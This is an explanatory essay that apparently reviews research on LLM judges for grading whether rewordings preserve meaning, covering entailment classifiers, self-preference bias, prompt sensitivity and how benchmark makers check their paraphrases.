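The larger model, Llama 3 70B, helped with full sentences, which resemble the dialogue items more, but made little difference with answers of a few words. So a more powerful model can have an advantage even on the entailment question. The evidence is indirect, because nobody checked the groups by hand. Llama 3 70B also had worked examples in its prompt, so size wasn't the only difference.

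A small model can catch up if its training fits the task. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) used about a million labelled examples to train a network to decide whether an answer matched a reference. The network had 210 million parameters, fewer than either classifier in the dialogue study. They also tested Qwen 3 0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters, with and without the same training. The table shows percentage accuracy on four reading tasks. The training covered the first two tasks but not the last two.

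| Dataset | Small matcher | Qwen 3 14B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 0.6B, untrained | Qwen 3 0.6B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90.8 | 86.3 | 89.6 | 70.0 | 90.1 |
| SQuAD | 89.3 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 62.7 | 84.9 |
| CoQA | 88.2 | 80.9 | 90.0 | 75.2 | 89.8 |
| DROP | 88.2 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 69.3 | 90.5 |

In the last two columns, where model size is the same, training added 15 to 22 points. Among the untrained judges, accuracy levelled off at about 10 billion parameters.

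The trained models had an unfair advantage because a language model, Nemotron, labeled both the training and test data, so they could learn its labeling patterns. But the labels were good, since people agreed with 97.5% of those they checked. A bigger limitation is that matching an answer to a reference is a more clear-cut task than judging a paraphrase. The study shows that a judge doesn't have to be large to do well, but it can't show how much GPT-4o's size helped on the dialogue sentences.

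### The question and the standard

GPT-4o answered the same question as the annotators, while the classifiers answered a different one, about entailment. The researchers then converted the classifiers' three labels into two. If this mismatch explains why GPT-4o did better, a small network trained to recognise paraphrases should outperform a similar one trained on entailment.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *UAlberta at SemEval-2024 Task 1*, tested two versions of RoBERTa, one trained on six paraphrase datasets and the other an entailment classifier. They ran both models on each pair of sentences in both orders, averaged the two probabilities, and compared the results with human ratings. The figures are rank correlations, where 100 means a model put the pairs in the same order as people did.

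| Method | Similarity of meaning | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on paraphrase | 76.9 | 73.6 |
| RoBERTa trained on entailment | 68.4 | 64.5 |
| Counting shared words | 72.8 | 73.9 |
| ChatGPT with worked examples | 89.2 | 82.0 |

Similarity is the more relevant column, because sentences can be closely related and still have opposite meanings. Training on paraphrase was worth 8.5 points there, while the entailment classifier did worse than a count of shared words. Shi and colleagues suggest that averaging entailment in both directions was too strict. But the paraphrase model was still well behind ChatGPT, so matching the question may explain only part of an LLM judge's lead. (ChatGPT may also have seen the similarity data in training.)

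The wording of the question also affects language models' judgments. Llama 3 became much stricter when Michail and colleagues changed "paraphrases" to "semantically equivalent" in its prompt. Both wordings concern meaning, so the added strictness did not come from switching from meaning to logic. When other researchers asked GPT-4o-mini about entailment to group short answers, it did not clearly outperform a classifier.

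A model can also be asked the right question but apply too strict a standard. Michail and colleagues trained a network on PAWS, in which the non-paraphrases closely resemble paraphrases, and then replaced some of them with unrelated pairs. With three-quarters replaced, the network's wrong acceptances rose from 30.0% to 69.1% and its wrong rejections fell from 18.3% to 3.2%. The proportion of paraphrases stayed the same, so the change came from the kind of non-paraphrase in the training data. MNLI's neutral pairs may have made the dialogue study's classifiers strict in a similar way.

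A rule stricter than the annotators' standard could easily produce the classifiers' 85%. Suppose a classifier is right about entailment 98% of the time, and that 54 of the 400 pairs are paraphrases without being entailments under the rule used. The annotators would then agree with it on

0.98 × 346 + 0.02 × 54 ≈ 340 pairs

which is 85%. If the sample contained about 100 paraphrases, roughly half of them would have to fail the entailment test. That is plausible, since all ten of the worked paraphrases in the study's prompt add a detail. On this explanation, nearly all the classifiers' errors would be wrong rejections, and a looser rule would remove most of them. The authors' complaint that the neutral label was too ambiguous fits this well.

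### A model judging its own sentences

GPT-4o wrote every continuation that it later judged, so some errors may come from self-preference, a language model's tendency to rate its own output too favourably.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied it in yes-or-no verdicts, the kind GPT-4o gave. They had 12 models judge whether outputs met requirements that a program could check, such as containing no commas. Their measure looks only at outputs that failed:

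ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A judge that passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' has a ratio of 1.5. For instructions like the one about commas, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly above it. On programming tests, GPT-5's ratio was about 20, although 97% of its verdicts were right. On a set of more subjective medical criteria, several models had ratios below 1, meaning they passed a smaller share of their own failures than of other models'.

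A judge may also pass its own bad answer simply because the question is too hard for it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work showing that naive comparisons can mix bias with differences in quality. To control for difficulty, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, had judges choose between two answers when the judge's own was worse. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse, and measured how much the judge's preference changed.

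This control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Some bias remained, especially in larger models. On a multiple-choice test, for example, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 23 percentage points more support than other models' wrong answers. GPT-4 showed the opposite bias on a small set of news summaries, giving its own inferior summaries 18 points less support.

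Neither study measured how GPT-4o judges its own paraphrases. But ordinary self-preference would be an odd explanation for its high score. GPT-4o wrote both the paraphrases and the non-paraphrases, so a bias towards its own text would make it accept too many of both. That would lower its agreement with annotators, unless they shared the bias.

GPT-4o more likely has a subtler advantage over other judges, which comes from having written the test sentences. When asked for paraphrases, it presumably wrote sentences that it would also accept as paraphrases, so the sample would contain few rewordings that people accept and GPT-4o doesn't. If so, its accuracy should fall when people or other models write the sentences.

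### The sample and the annotators

Suppose a share π of the items are paraphrases, and a system accepts a share r of the paraphrases and rejects a share s of the rest. Then

accuracy = πr + (1 − π)s

If both systems judged the same items, GPT-4o's lead was

π(r_GPT − r_class) + (1 − π)(s_GPT − s_class)

An unbalanced sample can make this lead larger or smaller, but it can't create one between systems with the same r and s.

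Unless the researchers chose the two samples in very different ways, a difference in the share of paraphrases can't explain the whole gap in accuracy. A large enough difference could, since a system that accepts 60% of paraphrases and rejects 99% of other continuations would score 98% on a sample with 3% paraphrases and 85% on a sample with 36%. But random samples from the study's pool would not differ that much. About a quarter of the continuations were intended paraphrases, and Utting and colleagues found that only a small share of the others happened to match the speaker's meaning.

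The annotators' procedure is another possible source of error. The main text describes the check as an annotation of "400 sampled judgements", which suggests that the annotators may have started from GPT-4o's verdicts and accepted them on borderline pairs.

This could have raised GPT-4o's score by a few points. But it could explain the entire gap only if GPT-4o had made 60 errors, as the classifier did, and the annotators had missed 52 of them. That seems very unlikely because so many pairs in the pool were easy.

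### An experiment that could decide

The dialogue study compared GPT-4o on the paraphrase question with classifiers on the entailment question. It did not test GPT-4o on the entailment question or a classifier trained on paraphrase. A better experiment would include all four combinations, and pairs for which the two questions have different answers.

| Pair | Is it a paraphrase? | Does each sentence entail the other? |
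|---|---|---|
| "Windy and rainy" and "rainy and windy" | yes | yes |
| "If it rains, the match will be off" and its contrapositive | no | yes |
| The magistrate's order, with "Wednesday" added | yes | no |
| The flight with its cities swapped | no | no |

Researchers could collect 200 human-written pairs of each kind. They would do best to leave out pairs like "vixen" and "female fox", because these entail each other without being logically equivalent. Ordinary readers would label the pairs for paraphrase and logicians for entailment, without seeing any system's output.

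Researchers can change the question for GPT-4o by changing the prompt. A classifier's training determines which question it answers, so they would need to train two copies of RoBERTa-large on the same sentences, one with paraphrase labels and the other with two-way entailment labels. They would then score each answer against the labels for its own question.

The scores below are invented. They show roughly what to expect, in percent, if each explanation were the whole truth.

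| Explanation | GPT-4o, paraphrase | RoBERTa, paraphrase | GPT-4o, entailment | RoBERTa, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o is skilled with meaning but not logic | 95 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| GPT-4o is larger and better trained | 95 | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| The question has to match the labels | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Only the last explanation predicts that GPT-4o's lead on paraphrase will disappear once RoBERTa has the right training. The other two, skill with meaning and size, can be separated by subtracting GPT-4o's lead on entailment from its lead on paraphrase. The difference should be 15 points if the lead comes from skill with meaning, and zero if it comes from size. With 800 pairs, the standard error of this difference would be about 2.6 points, so the experiment could easily detect a 15-point difference.

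Testing the remaining explanations only requires changing one thing at a time in the original study. These scores are also invented, starting from the reported 98% and 85%.

| Explanation | Change to the study | GPT-4o | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's rule was too strict | Lower the probability needed to count as entailment | 98, unchanged | 85 to 97 |
| GPT-4o wrote the sentences | Have people write them | 98 to 86 | 85, unchanged |
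| The two samples had different balances | Give both systems the same items | 98 to 89 | 85 to 89 |
| Annotators saw GPT-4o's verdicts | Hide the verdicts | 98 to 86 | 85, unchanged |

In reality, several explanations are probably partly true, and the changes in the scores would be smaller.

An easier test could use the generated continuations that Utting and colleagues have published. Someone could ask GPT-4o whether each sentence in a pair entails the other, and have new annotators label the same pairs for both paraphrase and entailment. GPT-4o's entailment answers would probably agree less well with the paraphrase labels than its original paraphrase judgments did. If the entailment answers were correct, the difference between paraphrase and entailment would explain the drop. If many were wrong, they would be the first direct evidence from these sentences that GPT-4o is weaker at logic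 than at meaning.

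## Using language models to grade whether meaning is preserved

Anyone who wants a language model to grade rewordings needs to know how often it accepts bad ones and rejects good ones on their kind of text, not why GPT-4o beat the entailment classifiers. The dialogue study's 98% figure doesn't give these error rates, because it combines both kinds of error and comes from short telephone remarks.

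Researchers most often need to check whether meaning is preserved in robustness benchmarks, which reword a test's questions to see whether a model's answers change. If a rewording changes the question's meaning, the benchmark will mark a correct answer to the new question as wrong. People can't check thousands of rewordings, so researchers usually have an LLM judge do it and compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones.

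### How benchmark makers check their rewordings

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions with typos, stray spaces, paraphrases and other changes. They counted a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stayed the same and the question still contained the information needed to reach it.

GPT-5 judged 2,400 questions with the four riskiest changes: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. It rejected five and judged that the other 99.8% kept their meaning. Three annotators also labelled 35 questions for each combination of test and change, or 840 in all. They agreed with GPT-5 on 94% and with each other on 89%.

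GPT-5 rejected only about one question in 500, but the annotators disagreed with it on 6% of their sample. They must therefore have rejected about 6% themselves, unless GPT-5 was much stricter on that sample than on the rest. The share of questions that kept their meaning under these four changes may be closer to 94%.

Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write the paraphrases and to score them from 1 to 5, so it may have favored its own work. GPT-4o's score matched the rounded average of three people's scores 83% of the time. But about 98% of the human ratings were 4 or 5, so the comparison shows little about how well GPT-4o detects bad paraphrases.

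In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used both a language model and an entailment classifier to check paraphrases. GPT-4.1-mini wrote paraphrases of questions from four tests. The researchers kept a paraphrase only if GPT-4.1-mini judged that it had the same meaning as the original and the classifier, trained on MNLI, found entailment in both directions with a probability of at least 0.75. Five annotators then judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing".

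| Test | Subject | Pairs checked | Agreement with the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Facts and common misconceptions | 232 | 98.0% |
| SimpleQA | Facts | 460 | 96.9% |
| MATH-500 | Competition maths | 180 | 94.6% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths | 380 | 92.4% |

The annotators apparently saw only pairs that had passed both filters. If so, about 8% of the accepted GSM8K paraphrases were bad, and the check doesn't measure how many bad ones the filters rejected. Each GSM8K question had 8.4 paraphrases on average, so if the errors were independent, nearly half of the questions would have at least one bad paraphrase. That could distort any score that requires a model to answer correctly under every wording.

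Adding a second LLM judge raised agreement on GSM8K to about 97.7% and made some strong models look more stable. Faghih and colleagues counted how often a model's result on the original question differed from its result on most of the paraphrases. With GPT-5 as the second judge, this rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, but stayed near 13% for GPT-3.5. The drops are only about a dozen questions each, but they suggest that bad paraphrases caused a fair part of the strong models' apparent inconsistency and little of GPT-3.5's.

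When GPT-5.4-mini served as the extra judge, the average number of paraphrases per question fell from 8.4 to 4.4. Only about 8% of the original paraphrases had been bad, so most of those it removed must have been good.

Longer texts give a rewriter more chances to lose something. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) had a language model rewrite other models' step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.1 then judged 100 rewrites per subject and rated 98% equivalent to the original in science, 93% in maths and 92% in logic. The researchers also compared 100 rewrites with the originals by hand but don't report a score. They think science problems mostly involve applying standard formulas, whereas maths and logic problems have intricate arguments in which a rewrite can lose a nuance. With so few cases, the 95% intervals for science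 (93% to 99%) and logic (85% to 96%) overlap.

A rewording can keep every step of an argument and still lose something that affects how a model continues it. The rewriting removed remarks such as "wait" and "let me check", a change that a test of logical equivalence would miss. When the models continued from the rewritten text, they expressed doubt in about 8% of sentences, down from 15% in their normal reasoning, and reached the right answer less often.

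### Four bad rewordings that changed a ranking

Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, found bad rewordings without asking a judge to compare meanings. They flagged a rewording when most models answered the original question correctly but got the rewording wrong. If several good models all change their answer, the most likely reason is that the rewording changed the question. The threshold was at least six of nine models, or at least three of four.

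They applied the four-model version to MathCheck, a published maths benchmark with 129 groups of related problems, and it flagged four rewordings, or 3.1%. When those four were removed, GPT-4o fell from second place to fourth, behind Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3, because it had given the expected answers to faulty questions that the other models failed.

The models' scores must already have been close, since removing four of 129 problems can shift one model against another by only about three percentage points. The rule also tends to penalise a model that disagrees with the rest. If three models are wrong and the fourth is right, the rule flags a good rewording and the fourth model loses credit for it. Someone should therefore read the flagged items before deleting them.

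Thomas and Thomas built a benchmark from theorems in a library that the proof checker Lean has verified. GPT-4o reworded each theorem in several ways, for example by reversing a comparison, spelling out a definition or changing a connective such as "if". Models then had to label each statement true or false. Every statement should have been true, but the audit flagged 11 of the 366 statements in the first version (about 3%) as faulty rewordings.

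The errors were spread very unevenly. Two annotators examined 15 rewordings with a changed connective and found seven wrong, or 47%. The 95% interval is wide, from 25% to 70%, and the annotators agreed only moderately before discussion. In all seven, GPT-4o had turned a one-way claim into a two-way one. One of the affected theorems was that if a number divides two others, it divides their sum. Replacing "if" with "exactly when" adds the claim that a number dividing a sum must divide both parts, which is false because 2 divides 3 + 5 but neither 3 nor 5.

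The benchmark marked models wrong for correctly calling such a statement false. Removing the seven bad rewordings cut the models' average failure rate on connectives from 22.2% to about 11%, so these errors in the test accounted for about half of the apparent weakness.

The audit costs less than $10, but it only catches a change of meaning that also changes the correct answer. If a rewriter turned "every multiple of 4 is even" into "every multiple of 6 is even", models would rightly call both statements true, and the audit would miss the change. In a trial with deliberately faulty rewordings, it caught all eight that made a true statement false, with no false alarms, but missed one whose truth value still matched the answer key. It also needs questions that most of the models can answer in their original form.

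### Connectives, quantifiers, negation and numbers

Changing one of these can alter what a sentence claims while leaving almost every word in place. The sentences below are invented. In each row, the last column gives a case that fits only one of the two sentences or makes only one of them true.

| Changed part | Original | Faulty rewording | Case that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connective | If a number is a multiple of 4, it is even. | A number is a multiple of 4 exactly when it is even. | 6 is even but isn't a multiple of 4. |
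| Quantifier | Every student solved a problem. | There is a problem that every student solved. | Ana solved only the first problem, and Ben only the second. |
| Negation | Not all the samples were clean. | None of the samples were clean. | Nine samples were clean and one was dirty. |
| Number | The bridge can hold at least 5 tonnes. | The bridge can hold more than 5 tonnes. | The bridge can hold exactly 5 tonnes. |

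These changes need separate checks because an average can hide them. In *FormInv*, the overall error rate was 3%, but the rate for the connectives that people examined was 47%. If connectives are a small part of a test set, a judge could miss every error in them and still have an excellent overall score.

Other kinds of rewording also differ widely in how reliably programs can check them. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had people label 4,452 paraphrases written by language models and compared the labels with the results of automatic filters. The filters combined grammar rules, small classifiers and similarity scores.

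| Kind of rewording | Accepted by the filters: share that people also accepted | Accepted by people: share that the filters kept |
|---|---|---|
| More formal style | 93% | 90% |
| Different prepositions | 89% | 91% |
| African American English | 83% | 76% |
| Synonyms | 67% | 91% |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | 43% | 72% |

A paraphrase also had to sound natural and make only the requested change, so some rejected paraphrases may have kept the original meaning. Even so, a single average for all five kinds of paraphrase would badly mislead someone who only wanted to change active sentences to passive ones.

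Numbers are the easiest to check, because a short program can list the numbers and units in both texts and report any mismatch. The program must treat "a dozen" as 12, and it should also compare phrases such as "at least" and "more than". For connectives, quantifiers and negation, a prompt can ask the judge to describe a case that fits one sentence but not the other. A person can quickly verify such a case. If the judge finds none, that is weak evidence of equivalence, since GPT-4o usually failed to build countermodels in *LogicSkills*.

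Measuring how well a judge catches these errors requires many bad rewordings, and a natural sample may contain few, so a practical solution is to plant some. To check whether models simply answered "true" to everything, Thomas and Thomas wrote a false version of each of 50 theorems by dropping a condition, widening a range, moving a boundary by one or asserting a false converse. The same methods would produce good test items for a judge. But planted errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones, so a judge's score on them is probably a little too high.

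### How many bad rewordings get through

Suppose a judge accepts 98% of good rewordings and rejects 80% of bad ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 rewordings when 5% are bad and when 47% are bad.

| | 5% bad | 47% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good rewordings | 950 | 530 |
| Good and accepted | 931 | 519 |
| Bad rewordings | 50 | 470 |
| Bad and accepted | 10 | 94 |
| All accepted | 941 | 613 |
| Share of accepted that are bad | 1.1% | 15.3% |

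The judge is equally skilled in both columns, but about 1 in 100 of the rewordings it accepts are bad in the first column, compared with about 1 in 7 in the second. The result for connectives is uncertain. If the true share of bad rewordings among all those involving connectives is between 25% and 70%, then between 6% and 32% of the accepted ones will be bad.

In the first column the judge agrees with people on 97% of rewordings, but accepting everything would score 95%.

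The judge's acceptance rate also differs from the share of rewordings that are really good. Let g be that share, r the proportion of good rewordings that the judge accepts, and s the proportion of bad ones that it rejects. The judge's overall acceptance rate is

a = gr + (1 − g)(1 − s)

and solving for g gives

g = (a + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

People have to label a sample to provide r and s. If the judge accepts 850 of 1,000 rewordings, and the labelled sample gives r = 0.98 and s = 0.80, then

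g = (0.85 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.65 / 0.78 ≈ 0.83

so about 833 rewordings are good. The judge accepts 817 of them along with 33 bad ones, and 3.9% of the accepted set is bad.

s is usually the hardest rate to estimate precisely, because bad rewordings are scarce. If the sample contained 50 bad rewordings and the judge rejected 40, the 95% interval for s runs from 67% to 89%. Over that range, the estimate of g varies only from 80% to 85%, but the share of accepted rewordings that are bad varies from 2% to 8%. The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new rewordings as on the labelled ones, but a judge tested on synonyms may do much worse on connectives.

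It is often simpler to run the judge first and then have people label a random sample of what it accepted and another of what it rejected. If A is the share of accepted rewordings that people find good, and R the share of rejected ones, then

g = aA + (1 − a)R

In the same example, A is about 96% and R about 11%, which again gives 83%. This method doesn't need r or s and measures the errors in the accepted set directly. If people find eight bad rewordings among 200 accepted ones, the error rate is 4%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 8%. The sample of rejected rewordings shows whether the judge is rejecting good ones. Faghih and colleagues seem to have labelled only what their filters kept.

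### The wording of the judge's prompt

Each of these error rates applies only to the model and prompt that produced it. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a range of judging tasks, each with five versions of the prompt. For example, one version asks whether a chatbot's response is "understandable", and another asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". All five versions were meant to ask for the same judgement, and people mostly agreed that they did.

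The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When the models judged the same texts five times with an unchanged prompt, kappa was 0.89. Human raters who received different versions of the prompt reached 0.80. The models' average across versions was 0.40 in the paper's main table, though the paper's text reports 0.24. In the task closest to grading paraphrases, rating from 1 to 5 how similar two texts are in content, the average was 0.39. GPT-4o did best at 0.54.

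High agreement between yes-or-no verdicts can hide disagreement about which rewordings are bad. The original prompt gave the same verdict as most of the five versions in 94.7% of cases, against 44% for rating scales, so Subasic and colleagues advise using a single prompt for yes-or-no tasks. But kappa was slightly lower for yes-or-no verdicts than for ratings (0.21 against 0.28). This can happen when almost all the verdicts are the same. For example, a judge might accept 95 of 100 rewordings under each prompt but reject a different five each time. Any two prompts would then give the same verdict on 90 rewordings without ever leading the judge to reject the same one. Anyone using a judge to remove a few bad rewordings should compare the rejections under several prompts before relying on one.

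Averages changed less between prompts than individual verdicts did. In three datasets with human ratings, the original prompt's correlation with those ratings was within 0.02 of the best prompt version's. Rankings of models varied more. Switching prompts changed the models' positions in 43% of comparisons when the task was to mark factual answers, but never in one set of everyday dialogues.

Combining prompts may help. On the dataset for comparing content and style, the average of the five prompts' scores had a correlation of 0.54 with human ratings. Using only scores that more than half of the prompts agreed on raised the correlation to 0.63. This comparison favors majority agreement because it leaves out every text on which the prompts failed to agree, and those were probably the hardest. The researchers didn't test whether running one prompt five times with some randomness would help as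 much. Five prompts require five times as many calls as one, but a small classifier that predicted which texts needed more than one verdict cut the average to about two calls per text.

### Choosing a grader

The right method depends on which changes would do harm.

| Purpose | Method | Cost | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational rewording | LLM judge | One model call per pair, more with several prompts; a labelled sample | Verdicts depend on the prompt; may accept small logical changes |
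| Text where added claims matter | Two-way entailment | Two runs of a small classifier per pair; a labelled sample | Rejects harmless details; can't guarantee logical equivalence |
| Text where logical form matters | Solver or proof checker | Translating both texts into formulas, and checking the translations | Exact only about the formulas; may fail to reach an answer |

An LLM judge can apply the loose standard that people use for conversation, and the prompt can state that standard. The dialogue study's prompt did this with a worked example of an acceptable pair. Such a prompt should also include an unacceptable pair and specify whether extra details are allowed. The judge should be a different model from the one that wrote the rewordings.

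Two-way entailment suits texts such as medical instructions or news summaries, where a reader could act on a claim that the original never made. It is strict about added information, which made it a poor filter for telephone remarks but is useful here. If omissions are harmless, as they usually are in a summary, checking that the original entails the rewording is enough. A large language model can also check entailment, but it costs more and wasn't consistently more accurate than a good classifier in the comparisons with human labels.

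Benchmark makers can also require a rewording to pass both an LLM judge and an entailment classifier, as Faghih and colleagues did. Suppose the judge has the error rates above and the classifier accepts 80% of good rewordings and 20% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, the pair accepts 78% of good rewordings and 4% of bad ones. Even when 47% of the rewordings are bad, only 4.3% of the accepted ones are. The true figure will be higher because real errors will overlap. For example, both systems can miss a misplaced "only if". A model can write more rewordings to replace the fifth of good ones that are lost, but the accepted ones may be unusually close to the original, which would make the tested models look more robust than they are.

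A solver or proof checker is worth using when even one wrong verdict in a hundred is too many. In the database tests, GPT-5 made only occasional mistakes, but because of them every reported bug was a false alarm. Given the correct formulas, a prover doesn't accept a pair that isn't equivalent, but it may reject or give up on a pair that is. No program can decide equivalence for every pair of formulas in first-order logic.

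Most of the effort goes into translating text into formulas. Language models can draft the formulas, but even o3-mini made mistakes, and a perfect proof is worthless if the formula is wrong. Thomas and Thomas started from theorems that Lean had already verified, yet they checked most of the rewordings with algebra software, fixed templates and expert review, and wrote Lean proofs for only 18 representative examples.
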